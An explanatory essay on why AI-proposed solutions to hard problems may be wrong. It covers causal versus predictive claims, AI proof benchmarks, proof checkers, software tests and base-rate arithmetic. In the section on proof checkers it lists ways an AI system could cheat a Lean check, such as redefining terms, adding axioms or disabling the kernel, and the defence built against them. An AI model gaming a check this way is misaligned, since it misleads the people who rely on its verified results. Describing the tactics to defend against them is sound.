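# Why a single AI answer to a hard problem cannot be assumed correct, and how to test a proposed intervention before adopting it

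## What is an AI system claiming when it proposes a solution?

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. Language models, which take in and produce text, are the best-known kind, and a hospital's risk-prediction software is another. People now ask these systems for information and also for solutions, such as a proof, a drug molecule, a repair to a faulty program or a policy for a city. A proposal is a plan or answer that a learned system recommends and that nobody has yet checked. Many proposals are right, but a wrong one can read exactly like a right one. How to tell them apart depends on what kind of claim the proposal makes and what kind of check the problem allows.

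### Where the answer comes from

A language model is a large network of simple units with connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. For text, the task is mostly to predict what comes next. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may reward outputs that people prefer or, for tasks such as mathematics and computer code, outputs that pass a check of correctness. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer.

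An answer is therefore new text that the network computes from the question and from patterns it learned in training. Those patterns can contain a great deal of accurate knowledge, but none of these stages requires anyone to follow the model's advice in a hospital or a town and record what happened.

A language model produces fluent text by the same process whether the content is true or false. A human adviser's fluency in technical language is some evidence of competence, because it usually takes years of study to acquire. But a language model has that fluency in nearly every field, including fields where its answers are poor.

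The wording of an AI's answer affects how much readers trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) found that people overestimate how often language models are right, and that longer explanations make them more confident. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

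*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. When the model's answer came without sources or an explanation, participants agreed with it 78% of the time if it was wrong and 67% of the time if it was right. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, and they warn against generalizing from the result. Still, people most want outside help with hard questions. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. On medical questions, *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) found that higher stated confidence went with lower correctness.

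### Fact, forecast and cause

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group finds that 15% of its patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. It asks a language model how to lower that rate. The model proposes that a nurse call each patient on the third day after discharge and predicts that the readmission rate will fall to 12%.

That exchange could contain three kinds of claim. "Fifteen percent of patients come back" is a statement of fact, which the group can check against its own records. "This patient has a 40% chance of coming back" is a forecast of what will happen if care goes on as usual, and the group can test a batch of such forecasts by waiting 30 days. "A call on the third day will bring the rate down to 12%" is a causal claim. It compares the rate with the calls to the rate without them, and the hospital will see only one of the two. *Data science is science's second chance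 to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) makes nearly the same distinction between description, prediction and "counterfactual prediction", which means working out what would have happened had the world been different.

A forecast and a causal claim concern different quantities. Let Y be 1 if a patient returns within 30 days and 0 otherwise, and let X be everything the hospital knows about the patient at discharge. A forecast estimates Pr(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a return given X. Let Y(1) be the value Y would take if the patient got a call, and Y(0) the value without one. Only one of these can be observed for any patient. The causal claim is about the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across all the patients, which the model estimates as 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03.

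Sosa and Betancourt (2026) explain in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that records of ordinary care do not in general determine that average; determining it takes a suitable study design or extra assumptions. They also prove that when two possible states of the world would generate identical data but differ in the quantity of interest, no estimation method can converge on the right value in both, however much data of that kind or computing power it uses. A more capable model is therefore subject to the same limit.

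The 12% is a claim about what the calls will cause, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast. Suppose the group starts its calls just as a bad flu season ends, and the rate drops to 12%. The forecast was right, but if the rate would have dropped to 12% anyway, the causal claim was false and the nurses spent their time without reducing readmissions. A programme that works can also look like a failure, for example if the rate stays at 15% in a year when it would otherwise have reached 18%.

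An intervention is an action taken to change an outcome, so proposing one always involves a causal claim. If the same patients will be readmitted with or without the call, reducing readmissions is not a reason to make it. Facts and forecasts can support a causal claim, but even a very good forecast may not settle it. Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, trained a forecasting model on 617,841 discharges from the Mayo Clinic's 19 hospitals. Its average predicted risk was 16.5%, and the observed readmission rate was 16.3%. To estimate what follow-up care might achieve for the patients it flagged, the researchers still had to assume an effect, which they set at a 20% relative reduction in risk based on earlier studies. They told readers not to treat the results as causal. The invented model's predicted fall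 from 15% to 12% is also a 20% relative reduction, which the researchers labelled an assumption even though they had more than 600,000 records.

Hernán and colleagues give a more obvious example. An algorithm may find that an earlier hospital stay helps to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but it would clearly be wrong to conclude that hospitals should stop admitting people. The error is harder to see when the prediction suggests an action that sounds helpful. Sosa and Betancourt note that a system asked who should get a treatment may name the patients at highest risk, who may not be the ones the treatment would help most. Because the system answers both questions in much the same confident style, the user may not notice that it has answered an easier question than the one they asked.

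Accurate figures can still mislead about whether telephone calls prevent readmission. *Assessing the Impact of Nurse Post-Discharge Telephone Calls on 30-Day Hospital Readmission* studied 5,507 patients and found that 5.8% of those who completed a nurse's call were readmitted, against 8.6% of the rest. Nguyen, Baecker and colleagues (2021), in *Association between post-hospital clinic and telephone follow-up provider visits*, found the opposite pattern in a Californian health system, where 17.3% of patients who had a telephone appointment were readmitted, against 14.2% of those with no appointment. After the researchers adjusted for patients' likelihood of getting a call or appointment, neither study found a clear overall difference, though Nguyen and colleagues still estimated a 9% lower risk among high-risk medical patients. People well enough to pick up the phone were probably already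 less likely to return, and the telephone appointments went to older and frailer patients. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when a third factor affects both the action and the outcome.

In some settings, a forecast and a causal claim are equivalent. Hernán and colleagues give the example of the board game Go. Its rules determine what every move leads to, so a program that predicts the game well can also predict what a different move would have done, and it can play as many practice games as it needs. They contrast Go with choosing a dose of epoetin, an anaemia drug, for people with kidney disease, where nobody knows all the rules and trial and error kills patients.

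### What it takes to check an answer

Problems also differ in how well their solutions can be checked. A mathematical proof allows an exact check. Once someone has written it in a formal language, a proof-checking program such as Lean verifies every step. The result does not depend on who or what produced the proof, and a failed check harms nobody. People must still judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means.

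Other answers can be tested within hours or weeks. A chemist can make a proposed molecule and test whether it binds to its target, and an engineer can run a repaired program on a set of tests. These results cover only what was measured. Finding out whether a molecule that binds also helps patients requires separate, much slower tests, so a single proposal may need several kinds of check in turn.

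Often the only way to find out whether a health programme or a law works is to try it in the real world and wait. The trial takes months or years and may harm the people it affects, and other conditions keep changing in the meantime.

These differences also affect what AI systems learn to do well, because training can reward correctness only where something can check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marked progress by reasoning models in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where each step can be verified. Some of that skill may well carry over to hospital policy, but a record of correct proofs is still weak evidence that a system is right about a nurse's phone call.

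When conditions keep changing, the standard way to test an intervention is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives it. Apart from chance differences, both groups then face the same flu seasons and include similar proportions of frail patients, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the intervention. Yiadom, Domenico and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a Follow-up Telephone Call Program on 30-Day Readmissions (FUTR-30)*, ran a trial similar to the invented example. They randomly assigned 3,054 patients to either a nurse's call three to seven days after discharge or usual care. Readmission rates were 14.9% with the calls and 15.3% without. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.1, which just excludes the three-point fall in the example.

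A trial in one hospital does not settle whether a proposal will work in another, so it helps to know the base rate, which is the share of comparable proposals that turn out to work, before considering anything specific to this one. (The 15% in the example is a readmission rate, not a base rate.) Two other trials tested a single call. *Do Post Discharge Phone Calls Improve Care Transitions?* (Soong, Kurabi and colleagues, 2014) found no effect on hospital use, but its 328 patients were too few to settle the question, and the callers were not clinicians. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,091 Canadian patients, who were allocated partly by chance and partly by how many nurses were free. Emergency visits fell with the call, but readmissions within 30 days were 6.6% with it and 6.7% without.

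None of the three trials reduced readmissions, but they are only a handful and not a full count. Results look better in a wider comparison class. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026, cites pooled results in which discharge communication programmes of many kinds were associated with a 31% lower risk of readmission. The base rate therefore depends on which class someone decides the proposal belongs to.

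A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. One simple test uses multiple-choice questions. If exactly one of four options is right, the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answer was presented as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when it was presented as the user's.

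A check is independent when an error in the answer does not make an error in the check more likely. In *Modern Perspectives on 30-Day Hospital Readmission Reviews* (Kurapati, Bousserhane and colleagues, 2026), five hospital doctors judged which readmissions better care could have prevented, and none of them reviewed their own patients. A language model's check of its own plan lacks this independence, because whatever caused an error in the plan may also cause the model to miss it.

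### What would have to be true for the phone call to work

Of every 1,000 patients in the hypothetical hospital group, 150 are now readmitted. The predicted number is 120, so the calls must prevent 30 readmissions. That requires all of the following to be true.

- The 15% is accurate, includes patients who returned to a different hospital, and would have stayed at 15% without the calls.
- Enough of the readmissions are preventable. Kurapati and colleagues judged 133 of 481 to be so, or 28%, and cite earlier estimates that run from 5% to 79%.
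- The patients are still at home on the third day. In *Readmissions after Hospitalization for Heart Failure, Acute Myocardial Infarction, or Pneumonia*, between 13% and 19% of 30-day readmissions among adults under 65 came within three days.
- They answer the phone. Callers completed the call with 45% of patients in the trial by Du and colleagues, and with 69% in the one by Soong and colleagues.
- The call uncovers a problem that the nurse can put right in time. Du and colleagues report that 40% of completed calls turned up at least one gap in the patient's understanding or follow-up care, yet readmissions barely moved.
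- The nurses' hours do not come out of other work that was preventing more readmissions, and patients stay at home because they are well, not because the call put them off seeking help.

A rough calculation with these borrowed figures suggests that the calls could not prevent the 30 readmissions required for the prediction to hold. If 15% of the 150 readmissions happen too early for the call, about 127 remain. If 69% of those patients answer, the nurse speaks to about 88. If 28% of those 88 readmissions are preventable, the calls could prevent at most about 25. If only 45% of patients answer, the maximum falls to about 16.

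This calculation does not refute the proposal, because its figures come from different hospitals, it leaves out any benefit from voicemails, and a preventable share of 50% would make the target achievable. But it does show where the 12% figure is most likely to be wrong. The hospital group could get its own numbers for early returns and answered calls from its records and a few weeks of telephoning.

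## How often are AI answers to hard problems wrong when they can be checked exactly?

Some of the best measurements of how often AI systems get hard questions wrong come from mathematics, because mathematicians can find the error in a bad proof before anyone relies on it. Checking a predicted readmission rate of 12%, by contrast, requires making the phone calls and waiting. In December 2025, about two thirds of the answers that a Google DeepMind system had passed as potentially correct turned out to be wrong. In October 2026, the best system in a refereed test of unpublished research problems got nine out of ten right. The problems and the marking differed, so the gap between those figures doesn't reflect progress alone, but systems that entered the refereed test twice did better the second time.

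### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The prolific 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions and conjectures. A conjecture is a statement that someone thinks is true but nobody has proved, and a single case where it fails, called a counterexample, refutes it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public database of Erdős's problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system named Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database listed as open in early December 2025.

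Aletheia's verifier, which checks draft solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 of the 700 responses. Mathematicians then graded those 212 and reached a clear verdict on 200. Of these, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Only 13 of the 200 (6.5%) correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

More than two-thirds of the answers that passed the system's own check were therefore wrong. The verifier was still useful, because the team had too few experts to read 700 solutions. Nobody graded the 488 responses it rejected, so we don't know how many of them were correct.

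The other 50 technically correct answers addressed the wrong question. Most often, a technical term had two accepted meanings and Aletheia used the one that wasn't intended. Some problems had lost a condition in transcription, which made them far too easy. Of the 13 remaining answers, eight matched solutions already in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, though the researchers judged that none would make a research paper by itself. They had counted nine new solutions before the last round of checking, which took them longer than looking for mathematical errors.

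The same 200 responses therefore have an error rate of 68.5% or 93.5%, depending on what someone wants from the answer. Both rates are for problems that nobody was known to have solved, so a low success rate is unsurprising.

### Unpublished problems and blind referees

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids that difficulty by using problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so a solution is known to exist but isn't available to any model. The project began in February 2026 with an informal batch of ten problems open to anyone. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the organisers found that public models confidently produced proofs for all ten and that two were correct. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much the AI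 had done without human help.

For the next batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten new problems and 24 hours to solve them without human assistance. Two or three specialists read each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The top two ratings counted as a pass. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was sure that a specialist could fix it and that the fix wouldn't need review. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

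The four systems submitted 39 answers, of which the editors passed 17 and failed 22 (56%). OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles each passed on five of the ten problems. A harness is software that calls a model many times, splits up the work and checks drafts. A harness from Princeton passed on one problem, after technical faults had spoiled part of its run.

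ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, answered nine of the ten problems, and six of its answers passed. Errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from submitting anything for the tenth. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model ProofCouncil mostly relied on, solved that problem by itself, so the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. That is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven".

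The third batch followed in October with ten new problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five entrants, two of which can be compared with June.

| Entrant | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model by itself | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro: 5 of 10, for $117 | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10, for $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 submitted, for $3,186 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

First Proof (2026) announced that both entrants got two more answers right than in June, which implies a seventh correct answer for ProofCouncil in the June batch. In October, the harness got two more problems right than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost about $1,850 more.

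The other entrants did worse. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports scores of four for the harness MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and zero for Humanize. Humanize uses Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Its submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. Siege submitted only five answers, and three were right. The organisers had introduced negative marks for wrong answers so that declining to answer could score better than guessing.

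Ten problems are a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from a large pool, seven right answers would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. They were not drawn at random, because several public models had already failed on all ten before the organisers selected them for the June batch. GPT-6 Astra's error rate on ordinary mathematical questions should therefore be much lower than 30%, but there is less reason to expect this for a question that other models have failed on.

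### Where the wrong proofs went wrong

Abouzaid and colleagues found from the June referees' reports that the AI solutions repeatedly treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. The solutions sometimes attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" and sometimes cited a paper that did not contain it.

In an extreme case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered a geometry problem by deducing the result in a few easy lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem. All three referees noticed that the theorem is essentially the problem itself and that Guth's paper contains no such statement.

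The same model's error on a problem about random processes was harder to see. The solution depended on whether a certain equation could have more than one long-run equilibrium. The model cited a known result as holding everywhere, but it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. The difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The model presented its answer as a complete proof, and the organisers noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

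A reader who checks a few pages at random is likely to miss errors of this kind, because most of the pages deal with the easy parts and are correct. It is better to identify the hardest step and read it along with every source it cites. This was easier for at least four of the 22 failed answers, because the text states that the solution is only partial or points out the gap.

Several answers that passed did not properly credit earlier work. Three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz. Two of them did not cite his paper, though they reused its labels for the parts of the figure. The referees still counted the mathematics as correct. ProofCouncil's answer on random processes, by contrast, was essentially flawless, used a different approach from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger result in the process. Citations had improved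 by October, but the referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 well-defined, unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. The test marked only the final answers, so a faulty derivation could still pass. This makes it more lenient than First Proof, where a referee follows the whole argument. Even so, a 2% error rate is very low for work this difficult.

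Several of the model's answers were first marked wrong. When the researchers rechecked them, they found that the model was right and the human solutions contained the errors.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as systems improve. In an invented example, a test has 50 questions. The answer key is wrong on three, and the system is wrong on one other. The system scores 46 out of 50, an apparent error rate of 8%, but its true error rate is 2%. The same three mistakes would hardly affect the measured error rate of a system that was wrong half the time. A disagreement between a strong system and a reference answer is therefore a reason to check both.

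### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model about 372 open problems, in fields from geometry to computer science. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof that the program Lean had checked.

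The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it.

A sign error can do this much damage because a proof often depends on some quantity not being zero. Suppose a proof that an object exists relies on the sum 1 + 1 = 2 being nonzero. If the second term should have been negative, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0 and the proof fails. Any later proof that relies on the object then fails too, even if it contains no mistake of its own. The later result may still be true, and someone may find another way to prove it.

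OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI would correct errors where possible and otherwise withdraw the papers. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for frontier research.

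The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) include only the fatal errors found within about a day, in a collection that would take specialists months to read, so the true error rate could only be higher. Where a result has a complete formal proof, however, Lean would have rejected the proof if it contained a sign error.

The risk of error also accumulates when one paper relies on others. The release includes a 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions. That paper relies on two other new results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues listed as unconfirmed on 10 October. If each of the three arguments had an independent 95% chance of being right, an illustrative figure, the chance that all three were right would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Formal checking is therefore most valuable for the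 papers that others build on. One such paper, 199 pages long, concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced. Four other papers in the release cite it, and it has a Lean proof.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, every step of a proof must follow from definitions, earlier theorems or a short list of axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step and either accepts the whole proof or rejects it.

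An acceptance means that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Some care is needed even to be sure of that, because a submission can look like a proof without being one. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list ways in which an AI system could cheat:

- It could prove a theorem that only resembles the one it was set.
- It could redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivially true.
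- It could add the desired result as an extra axiom, or leave a placeholder where a step should be.
- It could switch off the kernel's check while the code compiles.

They guard against all of these with a program called Comparator. It keeps its own trusted copy of the statement and accepts only a proof of exactly that statement, with no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It then runs the entire proof through the kernel again, in an isolated environment that the AI system cannot reach. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation.

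No program can confirm that the trusted statement is the one people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" when copying it into Lean, the number 2 is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a disproof, even though it is irrelevant to Goldbach's conjecture.

Erdős problem 75 is a real and much subtler case. Aletheia correctly solved the problem as listed, which was not trivial. Feng and colleagues then learned from outside experts that the listed version was not the intended one. Bloom's database had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős, so the flaw was in Erdős's own wording. A proof checker would have accepted a formal proof of the listed version.

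Mis-stated problems are common in new mathematics too. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to OpenAI's models. Some of the proposed counterexamples, such as a graph with a single point, were so simple that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures had almost certainly meant to exclude them. The accompanying text sometimes included a note that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated", followed by a corrected version.

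The risk of checking the wrong statement is smallest when the statement is short and familiar. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No person could have read the proof in that time, but Lean checked it by machine, so people only had to check the statement and the definitions behind it.

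Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement in the October paper on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room to rig the statement. But they also noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release as a whole matched the original problems.

Formal checking can also take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved a well-known Erdős problem about distances between points, the written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep earlier result that nobody had yet put into Lean. A missing formal proof is therefore weak evidence that a result is wrong, since the groundwork for checking it may not exist.

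### Tests that wrong code can pass

Programmers write tests that run their software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each test covers only one case. Programmers rarely write a proof that the software is correct, which would cover every case in the statement being proved.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a function that gives the number of days in February for any year. The system writes one that returns 29 if the year is divisible by 4 and 28 otherwise. Tests for 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028 all pass, but the function is wrong, because 2100 is divisible by 4 and will not be a leap year. Testing every year from 2001 to 2099 would not reveal the error, because the simple rule is correct for all of them.

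Tests also leave out much of what a project needs from a repair. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source software to review AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests of a widely used benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, so a test score can greatly overstate the share of usable repairs. The figure does not describe current systems, because the AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human programmer would.

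When a theorem is mis-stated or a set of tests is incomplete, a machine can correctly confirm that an answer meets the written requirement even though that requirement is not quite what people wanted. Tests can also miss errors because the answer may meet the requirement only on the inputs tested.

### Successes without a count of attempts

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, each with a Lean proof. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison remarked that there was no information on how many problems the company had tried and failed to solve (Willison 2026).

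Ten successes would be a rate of 50% if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but 0.25% if it had tried 4,000. The ten proofs are equally valid either way, so a mathematician can use one without knowing the rate, but someone about to rely on the model's next answer without a proof checker needs to know it. Leech and colleagues show how much the rate can vary. The model behind the October release produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, compared with 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement.

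In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also pointed out that companies often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, that outsiders cannot tell how much mathematicians guided the system, and that part of a solution may already have been published. The last problem caused public embarrassment in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and all ten turned out to have solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues say they emphasised their own failures on Tao's advice.

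Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance so that they could measure a success rate. Bloom chose 68 Erdős conjectures, all open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof or disproof that the proof checker Comparator would accept. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other models resolved none.

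GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts ran out of money without a verified proof, a failure rate of 97%. These failures misled nobody, because the exact check prevented any wrong proof from being accepted. The same failure rate would be much more harmful in a field without such a check, where wrong answers could go undetected. At this success rate, resolving a problem costs roughly $10,000, which the researchers think may be modest for an important problem.

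The rate also depends on how much effort goes into the attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and the total solved rose to five of the 68, at a cost of more than $220,000. Two of those five were solved in only one attempt out of three. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release. GPT-6 Astra had solved very few of these open problems, yet a quarter were solved within three months of the benchmark's creation, so any failure rate measured in this field soon goes out of date.

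A count of attempts doesn't give an error rate, because a system can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. Jenne and colleagues let the models answer "unresolved", and after up to three tries the models had proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of the 200 conjectures. A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer then reviewed it, and 84% passed, but no expert checked them. In an earlier study, Aletheia's verifier had passed all 200 answers that Feng and colleagues graded, and mathematicians found 137 of those to be fundamentally flawed. The models in the newer study are much stronger, and the 84% may be about right, but people or a proof checker would have to check the answers to confirm it.

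## Why can the best proposal from a good system still probably fail?

Suppose a learned system endorses 80% of the proposals that would work and 20% of those that would fail. If only 10% of the proposals it evaluates would work, an endorsed proposal has a 31% chance of working.

A system might evaluate 1,000 proposals, of which 100 would work and 900 would fail. If it endorses 80 of the good proposals and 180 of the bad ones, only 80 of its 260 endorsements, or about 31%, are right. The system is good at telling the two kinds apart, but it sees so many bad proposals that most of its endorsements are wrong.

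### Bayes' rule

The general formula for this calculation is Bayes' rule. If W means that a proposal works and E means that the system endorses it, then

Pr(W | E) = Pr(E | W) × Pr(W) / [Pr(E | W) × Pr(W) + Pr(E | not W) × Pr(not W)]

The rule is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The system is four times as likely to endorse a proposal that works as one that fails (80% against 20%), so an endorsement multiplies the odds by four. The odds that an endorsed proposal works are therefore 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13.

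A second check of the same quality multiplies the odds by four again if its errors are independent of the first check's. This raises the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. But if the second check only repeats the first, all 260 proposals pass again and the probability stays at 31%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | After one endorsement | After two independent endorsements |
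|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 25% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

In the readmission example, a proposal works if it cuts the readmission rate from 15% to 12%. The three unsuccessful trials of a single phone call are consistent with a 10% base rate of success but don't establish it, because even if half of all such programmes worked, three in a row would fail one time in eight. If the hospital group starts from 10%, the model's endorsement raises the chance of success to 31%.

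Even the 31% chance of success assumes that the model rejects 80% of the programmes that fail. If it endorses every programme that sounds sensible, its endorsement adds no information and the chance stays at 10%. The group could check this by asking the model about programmes whose trial results it can't have seen, and counting how many of the failed ones it endorses.

### How often new drugs succeed

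Drug development shows how low a base rate can be even after years of expert work. A candidate drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mostly tests safety, Phase II gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works, and Phase III tests it in larger groups. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47% of programmes got through Phase I, 28% through Phase II and 55% through Phase III, and that regulators eventually approved 92% of those that applied. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching the market.

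According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, that figure comes from 10,954 programmes, each for one drug and one disease, and was 7.9% three years earlier. Other ways of counting give somewhat higher success rates. The usual industry benchmark is 10%, but *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises the studies behind it for covering short periods and for biases in how they count moves between phases. *Six decades of evidence* puts the failure rate at roughly 80% to 91% since the 1960s. On any of these figures, most drugs that scientists thought good enough to test in people never reached patients.

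AI seems to have improved drugs' success rate in Phase I trials. *Redefining drug discovery* cites an analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules had passed Phase I by the end of 2023, well above the usual rate. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a more recent rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small, newer drug companies, substantially higher than for similar companies' other programmes. In both analyses, however, the Phase II success rate was about the same as for other drugs. Both samples were small, and Roland found too few Phase III results to analyse.

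One explanation is that Phase I mainly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the biological idea behind it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing well-behaved molecules but has not yet reduced the risk of pursuing a given biological target. Another possibility is that the drugs pass Phase I easily because of which projects were chosen. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI-derived programmes address well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

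Either way, better molecules can raise the overall success rate only by a limited amount. If every AI-designed drug passed Phase I and Norstella's other rates stayed the same, 14% would reach the market. Raising the Phase II success rate from 28% to 56% would have about as large an effect, but there is no sign of that improvement yet.

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). This is weak evidence about the quality of these drugs, since trials take years and most of the drugs are recent. But some have already failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists Recursion's REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, and a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped after a competitor's data suggested that the approach wouldn't work well.

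### Why published findings don't settle it

A language model may support its proposal with published research, but the same arithmetic applies to research findings. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the probability that a positive finding is true as

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

Here R is the ratio of real to non-existent relationships among those a field tests, α is the chance that a study "finds" a relationship that doesn't exist, and β is the chance that it misses a real one. The formula is Bayes' rule in other symbols. If one tested relationship in ten is real, R is 1/9. With the usual α of 5% and a β of 20%, a positive finding is true 64% of the time. If the studies are too small and miss 80% of real relationships, the figure drops to 31%. Bias lowers it further.

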